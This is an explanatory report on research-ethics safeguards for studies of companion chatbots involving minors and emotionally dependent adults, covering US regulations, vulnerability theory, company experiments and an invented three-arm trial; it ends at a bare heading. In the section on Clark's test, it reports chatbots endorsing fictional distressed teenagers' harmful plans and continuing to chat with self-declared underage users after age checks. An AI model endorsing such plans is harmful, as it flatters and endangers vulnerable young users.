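# Research ethics safeguards for minors and emotionally dependent users in studies of companion chatbots

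## Companion chatbots and how research ethics protects people with limited autonomy

A companion chatbot is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term covers products sold for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general chatbots like ChatGPT when people use them the same way, as many do. To learn how these systems affect people, researchers have to study the users. Many users are children, and some are adults whose attachment to the companion may weaken their freedom to choose. Research ethics has had rules since the 1970s for people who cannot fully protect their own interests, but those rules were written with hospitals, prisons and residential institutions in mind, and some fit chatbot studies better than others.

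### Who uses companion chatbots

The point at which chatbot use becomes companionship is hard to define. In a letter he helped write for *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain complains that chatbots never declare a role. A teenager may open one for help with calculus and end up confiding in it as a friend or relying on it as a therapist, while the screen looks the same throughout. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (2026), prefer the wider term "social AI", which covers any tool with a large language model behind it and an interface that mimics human social behaviour, even if only by showing three dots while it "types". A study that recruited on that definition would include nearly every teenager who does homework with a chatbot.

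Researchers who want to study companion users have to ask people what they use the chatbot for. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey of American adults, lists such uses: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, and talking about feelings. The survey found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions of this sort with AI. A third of those, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

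The broadest figures on young people come from a study by the polling company Gallup, with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, published in November 2026. The study surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. On its page *Boston Children's Hospital*, Gallup describes it as a study of friendship, loneliness and wellbeing, with AI companionship as one part. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. But according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the countries, so respondents there were not randomly drawn from the population. People who answer online surveys may well use chatbots more than people who don't. The 33% figure also combines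 minors and adults.

Companion users in the Gallup study reported more loneliness than other young people. Across the 16 countries, a median of 93% of respondents had a close in-person friend, so young people without one can make up only a minority of those who use AI for company. Gallup's researchers cautioned, in passages that Gault quotes, that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship alters their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. A one-time survey cannot separate these possibilities, but an experiment might, which is the main reason to want one.

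Many children use chatbots before age thirteen, the minimum age set by the most popular ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used one. These figures count any use in free time. Homework is a common reason, but Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported from the same survey that children also turn to chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

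Readers of a study protocol should check which survey question produced its prevalence figure. In another letter in Issues in Science and Technology, an advocate at the nonprofit Common Sense Media wrote that three-quarters of teenagers use AI companions, more than double Gallup's figure. The ages and countries differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between having tried a product and having used it for company.

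### Willowbrook

Writers on research ethics usually trace its codes to notorious twentieth-century studies. *History of Human Challenge Studies* includes among them the wartime programmes of Germany and Japan, in which researchers forcibly infected prisoners. The standard case for research on children is a more recent American study, which its director defended for the rest of his life.

Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island, New York, was a residential institution for children with disabilities. Senator Robert Kennedy, the journalist Geraldo Rivera and others exposed its abuses and appalling conditions in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. Hepatitis was widespread on the wards. From the mid-1950s, the paediatrician Saul Krugman ran a research programme there involving more than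 700 children. *Back to WHAT?* reports that his team fed almost 100 uninfected children a suspension of the local virus, prepared from the stool of six children with jaundice.

Krugman had the parents' written consent. Later investigations cast doubt on its validity because the school had allegedly made participation in the study a condition of admission. Parents who had nowhere else to place a severely disabled child would have had little real choice.

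In 1971 the physician Stephen Goldby attacked the studies in the *Lancet*. Krugman replied that the children would inevitably have caught the same strains on the ordinary wards, that the research unit was cleaner and better staffed than the rest of the school, that the infection would probably be mild and leave the child immune, and that the parents had agreed. He could also point out that the work had helped to separate hepatitis A from hepatitis B and had produced a crude vaccine.

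The argument that the children would have been infected anyway holds only if one takes the conditions on the wards as given, and a doctor who knows that a ward is infecting children has duties besides studying the infection. Nobody knew enough to claim that the infection was mild. Cohen (2023), in *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of Sydney Halpern's history of the American hepatitis experiments, notes that for most of the period scientists had not identified the separate viruses. They were infecting people with a mixture of hepatitis A, B and C, and hepatitis B and C can become chronic.

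A researcher who studies companion chatbots can easily arrive at Krugman's first argument, that the study adds almost nothing because the teenager talks to the companion every night anyway. Sometimes that is true. It stops being true once the researchers change how the companion behaves, or see a child in trouble and go on collecting data.

Willowbrook was one of the examples in a 1966 article by Henry Beecher, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Beecher had reviewed 100 consecutive articles from one journal and found serious ethical problems in 12, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that the US Public Health Service had for decades observed poor Black men with syphilis without treating them. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which set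 up a national commission to work out principles for research on people.

### The Belmont principles and the vocabulary of consent

The commission responded with the *Belmont Report*, published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1979 and still the foundation of the American rules. The report sets out three basic ethical principles and pairs each with a practical task. Respect for persons leads to informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and maximize the balance of benefit over harm, leads to the assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and it governs the selection of participants. Researchers at Willowbrook had easy access to participants because the state had institutionalized the children, and the commission meant the principle of justice to rule out selecting people for that kind of convenience.

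Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous, by giving weight to their considered choices, and to protect people whose autonomy is limited. These duties can conflict, and *The Belmont Report* gives prisoners as an example. Respect seems to require letting them volunteer like anybody else, yet prison conditions may press them into volunteering. Under the report, even people with very limited comprehension should have the chance to choose as far as they are able, and any judgement that someone lacks autonomy should be reviewed periodically and will vary with the situation.

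An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is the committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Informed consent is a voluntary, informed decision to take part, made by someone legally and mentally able to make it. Children generally cannot legally give informed consent, so studies usually require parental permission and assent instead. Parental permission is a parent's or guardian's agreement that the child may take part. Assent is the child's own active agreement, so failing to object does not count.

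Consent depends on capacity and voluntariness. Capacity is the ability to understand a decision, see how it applies to oneself, reason about it and state a choice. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion and undue influence. The Belmont Report defines coercion as a threat of harm. Undue influence usually means an excessive or improper offer, but the report also includes threats to withdraw health services to which a person is entitled. The Willowbrook parents faced something close to such a threat if the allegation about admissions is true.

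A person can have the capacity to consent without being able to consent voluntarily. Nobody suggested that the Willowbrook parents could not understand a consent form. An adult who is deeply attached to a companion chatbot may be in a similar position, able to explain all of the study information but unable to refuse a study that controls access to the companion.

### The example trial

An invented study makes these questions concrete. No one has run it. The researchers in the example trial enrol 510 people who already use a companion chatbot. Of these, 300 are aged 13 to 17. The other 210 are adults who score high on a measure of emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a companion that the user finds hard to reduce and that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life. (Emotional dependence is not a recognised diagnosis.) The researchers divide both groups equally among three arms,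 so that each arm has 100 minors and 70 adults, and follow everyone for eight weeks:

- **Arm A:** participants use their companion as usual.
- **Arm B:** participants use the same companion, but it no longer makes statements of affection and commitment, such as telling users that it loves them or will never leave.
- **Arm C:** participants use the companion as in arm A, except for a two-week pause in weeks four and five.

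Comparing B with A gives the effect of the affectionate language, and comparing C with A gives the effect of the interruption.

### Fixed groups and layers of vulnerability

The older way to decide which of these 510 people need special protection is to use a list of groups. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human participants, names children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people at an economic or educational disadvantage as examples of those vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The health department's version adds detailed requirements for some groups, including children. Under this approach, the 300 minors in the example trial get protection automatically, but the 210 adults fit a listed group only if their dependence impairs their decision-making capacity, and for most of them it probably doesn't.

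The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis proposed a different approach in a 2001 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission. He argued that a board can't tell from a list of groups what makes their members vulnerable, and so can't tell what to do for them. He replaced the list with six questions about the person and the setting, each of which points to its own remedy. The table applies these questions to the example trial.

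| Kind of vulnerability | Kipnis's question, in brief | A case in the example trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Can the person deliberate about taking part? | A 13-year-old cannot picture what two weeks without the companion would be like |
| Juridic | Does someone with authority over the person have their own interest in the answer? | A parent wants the child off the companion and hopes for arm C |
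| Deferential | Could a habit of deference hide unwillingness? | A teenager goes along with the parent, or an adult follows the companion's advice to join |
| Medical | Does the person have a serious condition with no satisfactory remedy? | A dependent adult joins in the hope of a cure |
| Allocational | Does the person lack something important that the study supplies? | A lonely participant values the weekly call from the research staff |
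| Infrastructural | Can the setting support a safe study? | The company behind the companion changes its software halfway through |

Florencia Luna, an Argentine philosopher, argued in a 2009 article that vulnerability comes in "layers" that circumstances can add or remove, and is never a permanent "label" on a category of people. Being a woman is not in itself a vulnerability, but a woman in a country that restricts reproductive rights has one layer, and if she is also poor she has another. In later work Luna advised dealing first with layers that cause others.

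Her account fits the example trial well. A 17-year-old in arm A with close friends and an attentive parent has few layers. A lonely 13-year-old in arm C has several, and the researchers add another when they take the companion away at the start of week four. They can't change a participant's age, but they can foresee and reduce the layer they add. Radesky and colleagues suggest what some of the other layers might be. They cite a study in which 65% of 6- to 10-year-olds believed an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% would trust one with a secret. That study dates from 2021, concerned a voice assistant, and involved children younger than any in the trial, so its figures show little more than a tendency. Radesky and colleagues also write that teenagers' drive to attach to peers and weaker impulse control leave them more open to compulsive use, and that lonely or neurodivergent teenagers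 may be especially drawn to companions.

The drawback of layers is that they require judgement, and an ethics board under pressure can convince itself that particular children in a particular place run no extra risk. Krugman's defence took this form. A fixed rule for all children is crude, but it is hard to argue away. It seems sensible to treat the group rules as a minimum and use layers to decide what further protection a participant needs.

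The two main international documents largely base vulnerability on a person's characteristics and circumstances rather than on group membership. In its 2016 guidelines for health-related research, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) sought to avoid treating whole classes of people as vulnerable and told ethics boards to look for the characteristics that make individuals vulnerable. It still kept separate guidelines for children and for adults who cannot consent. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code for medical research, was revised in October 2024 and now refers to people "in a situation of more vulnerability" because of factors that may be fixed or may be contextual and changing. Neither document lists attachment to a chatbot, but both give a board grounds to consider it, which a bare list of groups might not.

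### The case against the label, and the cost of exclusion

Some ethicists distrust the word "vulnerable" altogether. Carol Levine and colleagues argued in 2004 that official documents had applied it to so many groups that it covered almost everyone, and that it stereotyped people by treating every member of a group alike. The complaint is partly justified for adult companion users. Many would resent the suggestion that affection for a chatbot makes them poor judges of their own interests, and for many of them it would be false. The label also encourages exclusion, since a cautious review board's easiest response to a vulnerable group is to keep it out of the study.

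Excluding people from research can also harm them, because decisions that affect them then rest on guesses. Infection researchers have long made this argument. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that many of the diseases studied this way mainly harm young children, who would gain most from new vaccines. It also lists reasons to exclude children: adult results may apply to them well enough, they cannot consent, the infection may be riskier for them, and the public may lose trust. The paper reports no known case since the Willowbrook era of researchers deliberately giving children a disease-causing infection.

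Nobody outside a laboratory would have given a child hepatitis virus to drink, but companies already supply companion chatbots to millions of teenagers, and without research people will learn little about the effects. The Belmont Report supports research in this kind of case, since one of its reasons for allowing research on children is that it can show that accepted routine practices are dangerous.

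Experts' own writing shows the gap in the evidence. In Issues in Science and Technology, the Common Sense Media letter cites "extensive research" showing that companions are unsafe for anyone under 18. Radesky and colleagues, who are just as worried, call the research limited and base their safety warnings largely on case reports and journalists' investigations. They predict that lonely teenagers will be drawn to companions, but the study they cite is of adults.

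Under the World Medical Association's 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must weigh the harms of excluding people in vulnerable situations against the harms of including them. Participants in such situations should receive support and protection suited to their circumstances, and the research must address their group's needs. Researchers should include a vulnerable group only if they cannot do the work with a less vulnerable one, or if excluding the group would perpetuate or worsen its disadvantage.

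The 210 adults in the example trial meet that condition fairly easily, since nobody can study emotional dependence in people who don't have it. Including the 300 minors is harder to justify. If Radesky and colleagues are right that adolescents attach differently, parents can't learn from adult results how affectionate language affects a 14-year-old, so arm B needs minors. The case for including minors in arm C is weaker, because researchers could first learn from adults how much distress a two-week pause causes. A board might reasonably want that answer before it allows researchers to try the pause on children.

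## Deciding whether a study needs ethics review, and whose

American law does not require an ethics board to look at every study of people. For a study of companion chatbots, the answer depends on four questions:

1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human participants, as the regulation defines them?
3. Does a federal rule, a state law or an institution's own policy cover whoever pays for the study or runs it?
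4. If so, does an exemption apply?

A study falls outside the Common Rule if the answer to any of the first three questions is no. If the answer to the fourth is yes, the study is exempt from most of the rule's requirements. Medical-device rules can separately require review, whoever funds the study.

### Research and human participants

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge (*Protection of Human Subjects*, current eCFR, section 46.102(l)). A company that compares two greetings to see which keeps more subscribers is probably not doing research in this sense. If its staff set out to publish a finding about affectionate greetings and loneliness, they probably are. The same section excludes journalism about particular people, so a reporter who interviews a family about their son's companion chatbot is not doing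 research, while a sociologist who interviews forty such families to find a pattern is.

Under 46.102(e), a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses or generates. Intervention includes changing a person's environment for research purposes. Arm B of the example trial, in which the companion stops telling users that it loves them, therefore counts as intervention even if no researcher speaks to a participant.

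Private information includes what people do where they can reasonably expect not to be watched or recorded, and what they disclose for a specific purpose and expect to stay private. The regulation's example is a medical record, and a year of conversations with a companion chatbot fits the description about as well. If researchers can readily tell whose conversations they are reading, they are doing human-subjects research. The definition of a human subject covers only living people, so it excludes a teenager who has died, but details in the teenager's chat logs about living parents and friends may be covered.

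### Who pays and who runs the study

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), 15 departments and agencies adopted the basic policy alongside the health department in 1991. A private company has to follow the rule for work funded by a federal grant, but generally not when it tests its own product with its own money.

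Many universities require ethics review for all their research on people, whoever funds it, and journals usually ask for evidence of that review. If a charity funded the example trial at a typical university, the university's own policy would still require the board to review it. A company has no such policy unless it chooses to write one.

Subpart D, the part of the health department's regulation that protects children, applies more narrowly than the basic policy. The eCFR's *To what does this subpart apply?* limits it to research involving children that the department conducts or supports. A study funded by another agency may therefore fall under the basic policy but not subpart D. Researchers in that position should ask whether their university applies subpart D anyway, because the answer can determine whether a survey of teenagers needs review.

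Federal rules also leave state laws in force where they add protection, and Maryland's goes furthest. Since 2002 it has required all human-subjects research to follow the federal regulations, regardless of funding. New York and Virginia require by statute that committees review some research outside the federal system, and California has a law on medical experiments. Their definitions differ, and a chatbot study might not meet all of them. A trial that recruits online across the country will probably enrol someone in Maryland, so its organisers need legal advice on that statute even if they work elsewhere.

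### When a companion becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations on consent (21 CFR 50) and review boards (21 CFR 56). They apply to clinical investigations of products that the FDA regulates, whether or not the research is federally funded. A federally funded study of such a product may have to satisfy both the FDA's regulations and the Common Rule. The FDA proposed changes in September 2022 to bring its regulations closer to the Common Rule, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it did not finalise them.

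Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a review board guide, gives the example of a chatbot that offers healthy students general tips on stress, sleep and exercise, which is probably a general wellness product. A chatbot meant to diagnose or treat depression probably is a device, and calling it a "wellness" tool does not change that if the recruitment material, the outcome measures or the screens participants see show a medical purpose. The same test applies to software a student wrote for a thesis.

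If the product is a device under investigation, the researchers must explain whether the study is exempt from the FDA's investigational-device rules, poses a nonsignificant risk or poses a significant risk. The board determines whether the risk is nonsignificant, and a significant-risk study needs FDA approval before it starts. UMass Lowell warns applicants that a finding of minimal risk under the Common Rule does not determine which category applies.

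The example trial probably falls outside the device rules, because emotional dependence is not a recognised diagnosis and arm B only removes a feature from a consumer product. That would change if the researchers advertised arm B as a treatment for depression and made depression scores their main outcome. Using the depression questionnaire only to spot participants who are getting worse would probably not make the companion a device.

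### Exemptions, and how they narrow for children

Section 46.104(d) lists eight categories of exempt research. Surveys and interviews come under (d)(2) if the study meets one of three privacy conditions. The researchers may record answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants. They may collect answers whose disclosure would not expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Or they may keep identifiable answers if a board carries out a limited review of the privacy arrangements. Disclosure could well damage the reputation of adults who describe sexual roleplay with a companion, so such a survey should be anonymous or go to limited review.

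The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", (d)(3), covers experiments on adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect. The researchers must also have no reason to expect participants to find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. In HHS's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), a federal advisory committee explained the exemption on the grounds that board review is likely to add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance.

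Both exemptions shrink or disappear when the participants are minors.

| What the researchers do | Adults | Minors, where subpart D applies |
|---|---|---|
| Survey or interview companion users | Exempt if the study meets a privacy condition | Not exempt |
| Observe public behaviour without joining in | Exempt if the study meets a privacy condition | Exempt if the records are anonymous or their disclosure would be harmless |
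| Observe public behaviour while taking part in it | Can be exempt on the same terms | Not exempt |
| Run a brief, harmless experiment | Exempt with prior agreement and a privacy condition | Not exempt |
| Analyse identifiable information that is already public | Exempt under (d)(4) | Exempt under (d)(4) |

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) FAQ page on research with children is out of date and may mislead researchers. It still cites the survey exemption as 46.101(b)(2), its number before the 2018 revision, and it counts six exemptions, describing five of them as working the same way for children as for adults. It doesn't mention the benign-intervention exemption or the fact that minors are excluded from it. The current text excludes them in both 46.104(d)(3), which refers to an "adult subject", and 46.401(c)(2).

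A study in which adults spend ten minutes with a warm version and a cool version of an unfamiliar chatbot, then fill in an anonymous questionnaire, might well be exempt if they agree beforehand, but the same study with 15-year-olds needs review. The example trial is not exempt even for its 210 adults, because eight weeks is not brief and researchers who withdraw a companion from dependent users have good reason to expect distress.

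Not all non-exempt research goes before the full board. The chair or an experienced member can review some minimal-risk studies alone under an expedited procedure, but only the full board can reject a study. For studies with children, the board must also place the research in one of four risk categories.

### Public posts by teenagers

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots without speaking to any teenagers. The researchers collected 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities, then used keywords and a language model to find those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The final set held 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Posters described finding comfort and a safe place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also losing sleep, neglecting schoolwork and feeling guilty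 about leaving the chatbot. One had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. An ethics board should consider this when it reviews the two-week pause in arm C.

Their institution's reviewers ruled that this was not human-subjects research, because the material was public and the team had no direct contact with users. The ruling follows the definition closely, since without contact there is no interaction or intervention, and a post on an open forum is hard to call private information. Even if they had decided otherwise, the exemption for publicly available information in (d)(4) would probably have applied, since it covers minors too.

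The ruling fits one part of the method less well. The definition of a human subject includes people about whom researchers *generate* identifiable private information, and the team used a language model to judge each poster's age. The model often added little, because many posters had stated their age or mentioned school. But a label of "probably a minor", linked to a username and a post about self-harm, is more sensitive than the post alone, and a board could reasonably ask how the team stores it.

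Even with the ruling, Namvarpour and colleagues left usernames, direct links and the names of the communities out of their results, and they paraphrased quotations to make the originals harder to find with a search engine. But an appendix lists the communities, which gives anyone trying to trace a post a place to start. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenagers' were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that teenagers had written. The keywords also favoured posts about attachment and distress, so the study can describe problems but cannot show how common they are.

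Small changes to such a study would require a board to review it. A researcher who messaged a poster to ask a follow-up question would be interacting with that person, and if the poster were 15, the survey exemption would not be available under subpart D. Joining a private chat group under a false identity would raise the same issue, among others.

### Fictional teenagers

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, avoided the problem by using fictional teenagers. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), he posed as three troubled adolescents in conversations with 10 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Replika and two Character.AI characters. Each adolescent sought support for two bad ideas. Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, though the paper's breakdowns by chatbot and by proposal both add up to 20.

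Nine of the 10 chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact. Three supported a 14-year-old's wish to date a 24-year-old teacher, and none supported trying cocaine. The companion Nomi endorsed five of the six proposals, more than any other product. Nomi and three other chatbots asked users to confirm they were adults, then kept talking to someone who gave a much younger age.

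Clark states that the study had no human participants and so needed no board approval. That is clearly right under the Common Rule, since neither a chatbot nor a fictional girl is a living individual. But such a study could involve real people at several points. If Clark had built his scenarios from identifiable patient records, or recruited teenagers to judge the chatbots' replies, he would have had to go through the four questions again.

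His method shows how a chatbot responds when a psychiatrist plays a scripted adolescent and presses it for a clear answer over 15 to 30 minutes, but not whether a real teenager would ask the same things or act on the replies. The products have also changed since 2025. Still, simulation takes few resources and puts no child at risk, so the researchers in the example trial should run similar tests on their companion before they enrol anyone. If it encourages a fictional 14-year-old to stop seeing her friends, arm A, in which participants use their companion as usual, needs added safeguards.

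### Company experiments on live users

In the best-known company experiment on emotion, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand and slightly more negative ones. Although the effect was tiny, the study drew a strong public reaction.

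Nobody asked users to consent to Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Its stated condition for selection was viewing Facebook in English, and it mentioned no minimum age. Cornell University, where the academics had worked on the project, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal's editor later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Each institution could reasonably defend its own part, yet no ethics board reviewed the experiment before it began.

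The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Maryland's statute did apply and took their complaint to the state's attorney general. Later in 2014, Facebook announced an internal review process for research.

Some ethicists defend this kind of testing. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has pointed out that companies constantly change their products for everyone without evidence or consent, and that people often object more to comparing two versions than to giving everyone either one. A companion chatbot company could remove declarations of love from its product for every user at once. If it tried the change on half of them first, it would at least learn whether the change hurt them.

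Meyer's argument is strong when either version would be acceptable on its own and the company acts on what it learns. It is weaker when a company tests something it expects to harm users, or keeps the results to itself. Under this argument, a 14-year-old and her parents also have no say. If a companion company ran arm B on its own users with its own money, the Common Rule probably would not apply, and neither would the FDA's rules unless the product had a medical purpose. State law might still apply.

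University researchers who work with such a company shouldn't rely on Cornell's reasoning. In the example trial they recruit participants and question them for eight weeks, so they are conducting human-subjects research even if the company's engineers make every change to the software. If the company also did the recruiting and questioning and passed on only summary results, the study might technically escape university review. A board that learns of such an arrangement while the study is still being planned should ask why the partners chose it.

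### Company money and OpenAI's teen grants

A company can also pay outsiders to study its product. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (September 2026) offered $5 million for independent research on people aged 13 to 17, up to $1 million per project. The money comes from OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, not its foundation. This funding does not bring a study under the Common Rule, so any ethics review the grant requires is a condition of funding. A university's own policy may also require review.

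The written conditions for studying minors are fairly demanding. Applicants must identify an institutional or independent ethics-review process and explain how they will handle consent and age-appropriate assent, with parental consent "where appropriate". They must also explain how they will protect privacy and respond if a participant discloses harm or imminent danger, and describe the team's expertise in child development, clinical work or safeguarding. A researcher could use these conditions as a first outline for an ethics board application.

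OpenAI says it will judge proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies. It may also prefer research involving ChatGPT, and it scores proposals on how well they complement its internal research. Grantees must send an interim update in the first quarter of 2027 and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages publication but does not require it.

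The first argument for taking the money is that evidence is scarce. Even *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a hostile essay, concedes that the field is not over-funded and that OpenAI is raising good questions. Nothing in the published call gives the company a veto over findings. If the researchers who care most about safeguards refuse company money, others will take it.

SmarterArticles is a blog with no special authority, but readers can check most of its objections against OpenAI's funding call. A panel of OpenAI's own experts and advisers chooses the winners. The call doesn't require pre-registration, which means publicly fixing a study's methods and main outcome in advance, and it encourages publication without guaranteeing the right to publish. The blog's objection about timing is less persuasive. It argues that a team funded in mid-November would have about four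 months before the interim update and would spend half of that time in ethics review, but OpenAI asks for early findings at that stage only "where appropriate".

OpenAI has a large stake in what the studies find. It launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026), three weeks before it opened the grants. It also faces lawsuits over users' deaths, including that of a 16-year-old, and denies the allegations. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the preference for ChatGPT could do harm by drawing researchers who need funding away from dedicated companions such as Nomi, which did worse than ChatGPT in Clark's test.

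OpenAI's teen grants offer weaker terms than the company has accepted elsewhere, and it is hard to see why they should. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the network's charter leaves research teams in control of their conclusions and provides for publication of negative and inconclusive results.

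OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants by 13 November, but it does not appear to have named any publicly by early December. Its earlier call, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries. In a January 2026 update, OpenAI said it had notified the winners of that call, but it did not name them either. Other companies are also funding work on chatbot safety. University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) announced a project with Carnegie Mellon University, funded by a $100,000 gift from Google.

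Company funding seems acceptable for a study like the example trial if the contract protects the researchers. Before approving the study, a board should read the grant agreement as well as the public call, and look for a written right to publish without the sponsor's consent. It should also ask the team to pre-register the study. The Common Rule lets a board require extra information for participants if it would meaningfully protect them, and parents deciding about arm B would surely want to know that the companion's maker was funding the study.

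### Which board, and who advises it

When several American institutions collaborate on research covered by the Common Rule, they generally have to rely on a single review board for the American part of the study. An institution can also use an outside board under a written agreement. Companies without their own board can pay an independent one, although a board that depends on fees from the companies it reviews has an incentive to please them.

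A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in a review, so a member who consults for OpenAI should step aside when the board reviews a study OpenAI funds. A board that regularly reviews research with children must consider including someone experienced in working with them. Boards can also invite outside specialists, who advise but do not vote. Few boards are likely to have a member who knows how companion products work, so inviting a specialist who does, along with an adolescent psychologist, would be sensible for the example trial.

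Boards could once look to a national committee for help, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), but the government terminated it effective 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. SACHRP had advised the health department since 2003 and wrote the 2017 advice on benign interventions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists research involving children and the use of AI in human-subjects research among the committee's recent subjects, so it was the natural body to consider companion chatbots.

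No federal body appears to have taken over the committee's role. PRIM&R, a professional association for people who work in research ethics, keeps the committee's past work available in *SACHRP Committee*, but that archive won't cover new questions. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections still publishes guidance, including the outdated page on children. For chatbot-specific questions, boards depend largely on universities' own documents, like the one from UMass Lowell, and two boards could easily reach different decisions about the same trial.

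## Classifying the risk to minors

Before approving a study of children under subpart D, an ethics board must decide how risky the study is and whether the children might benefit from it. These decisions place the study in one of four categories, which determine whether the board can approve it alone and help determine how many parents must agree. Studies of companion chatbots are hard to classify because nobody seems to have measured the chatbots' effects on children in a controlled trial, and because so many children already use them.

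### The four categories

The table lists the tests from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017). Research in all four categories also requires adequate arrangements for parental permission and the child's assent.

| Section | Level of risk | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal | Nothing further |
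| 46.405 | More than minimal, from a procedure that may directly benefit the child or from monitoring likely to help the child | The expected benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the available alternatives |
| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal, from a procedure with no prospect of direct benefit | The procedure resembles what these children already go through, or can expect to, in medical, dental, psychological, social or educational settings. The study is likely to produce vital knowledge about their disorder or condition |
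| 46.407 | Any research that fits none of the other sections | The study could help people understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem for children's health or welfare. The health secretary decides, after consulting experts and inviting public comment |

The FDA has matching rules at 21 CFR 50.51 to 50.54, according to the University of Washington's *Involvement of Children in Research*. If a companion chatbot counts as a medical device, the Commissioner of Food and Drugs handles the referral.

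Research is minimal risk if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. HHS tells review boards to consider the kind of harm as well as its probability and seriousness, and accepts that precautions can reduce a study's risk to minimal. A board with doubts about the two-week pause in arm C could ask for a shorter pause, or a way for participants to end it early, and then classify the revised study.

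The regulations do not define "minor increase" or "condition", and boards disagree even about "minimal risk", which the regulations do define. Seema Shah and colleagues surveyed 188 board chairs for a 2004 article in *JAMA*. Of these, 23% classed an allergy skin test as minimal risk, 43% as a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% as more than a minor increase. Boards will probably differ even more about eight weeks with a chatbot, because its risks are less well known than those of a skin test.

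Referrals to the health secretary are rare. In 2004 the National Institute of Mental Health referred a study in which researchers would give children a single dose of the stimulant dextroamphetamine and scan their brains. Some of the children had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the rest were a healthy comparison group. The institute's board could not approve the healthy children's part of the study under 46.406 because they had no disorder or condition. An expert panel discussed the study in public and recommended it with changes, and the government allowed it on those terms.

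Many chatbot studies could not take this route. According to HHS, the secretary considers research that the department conducts or funds. If a charity paid for the example trial and the FDA's rules did not apply, the university's board would have nobody to refer the trial to. The board could convene its own panel of experts, as some universities do, or turn the study down.

### Component analysis

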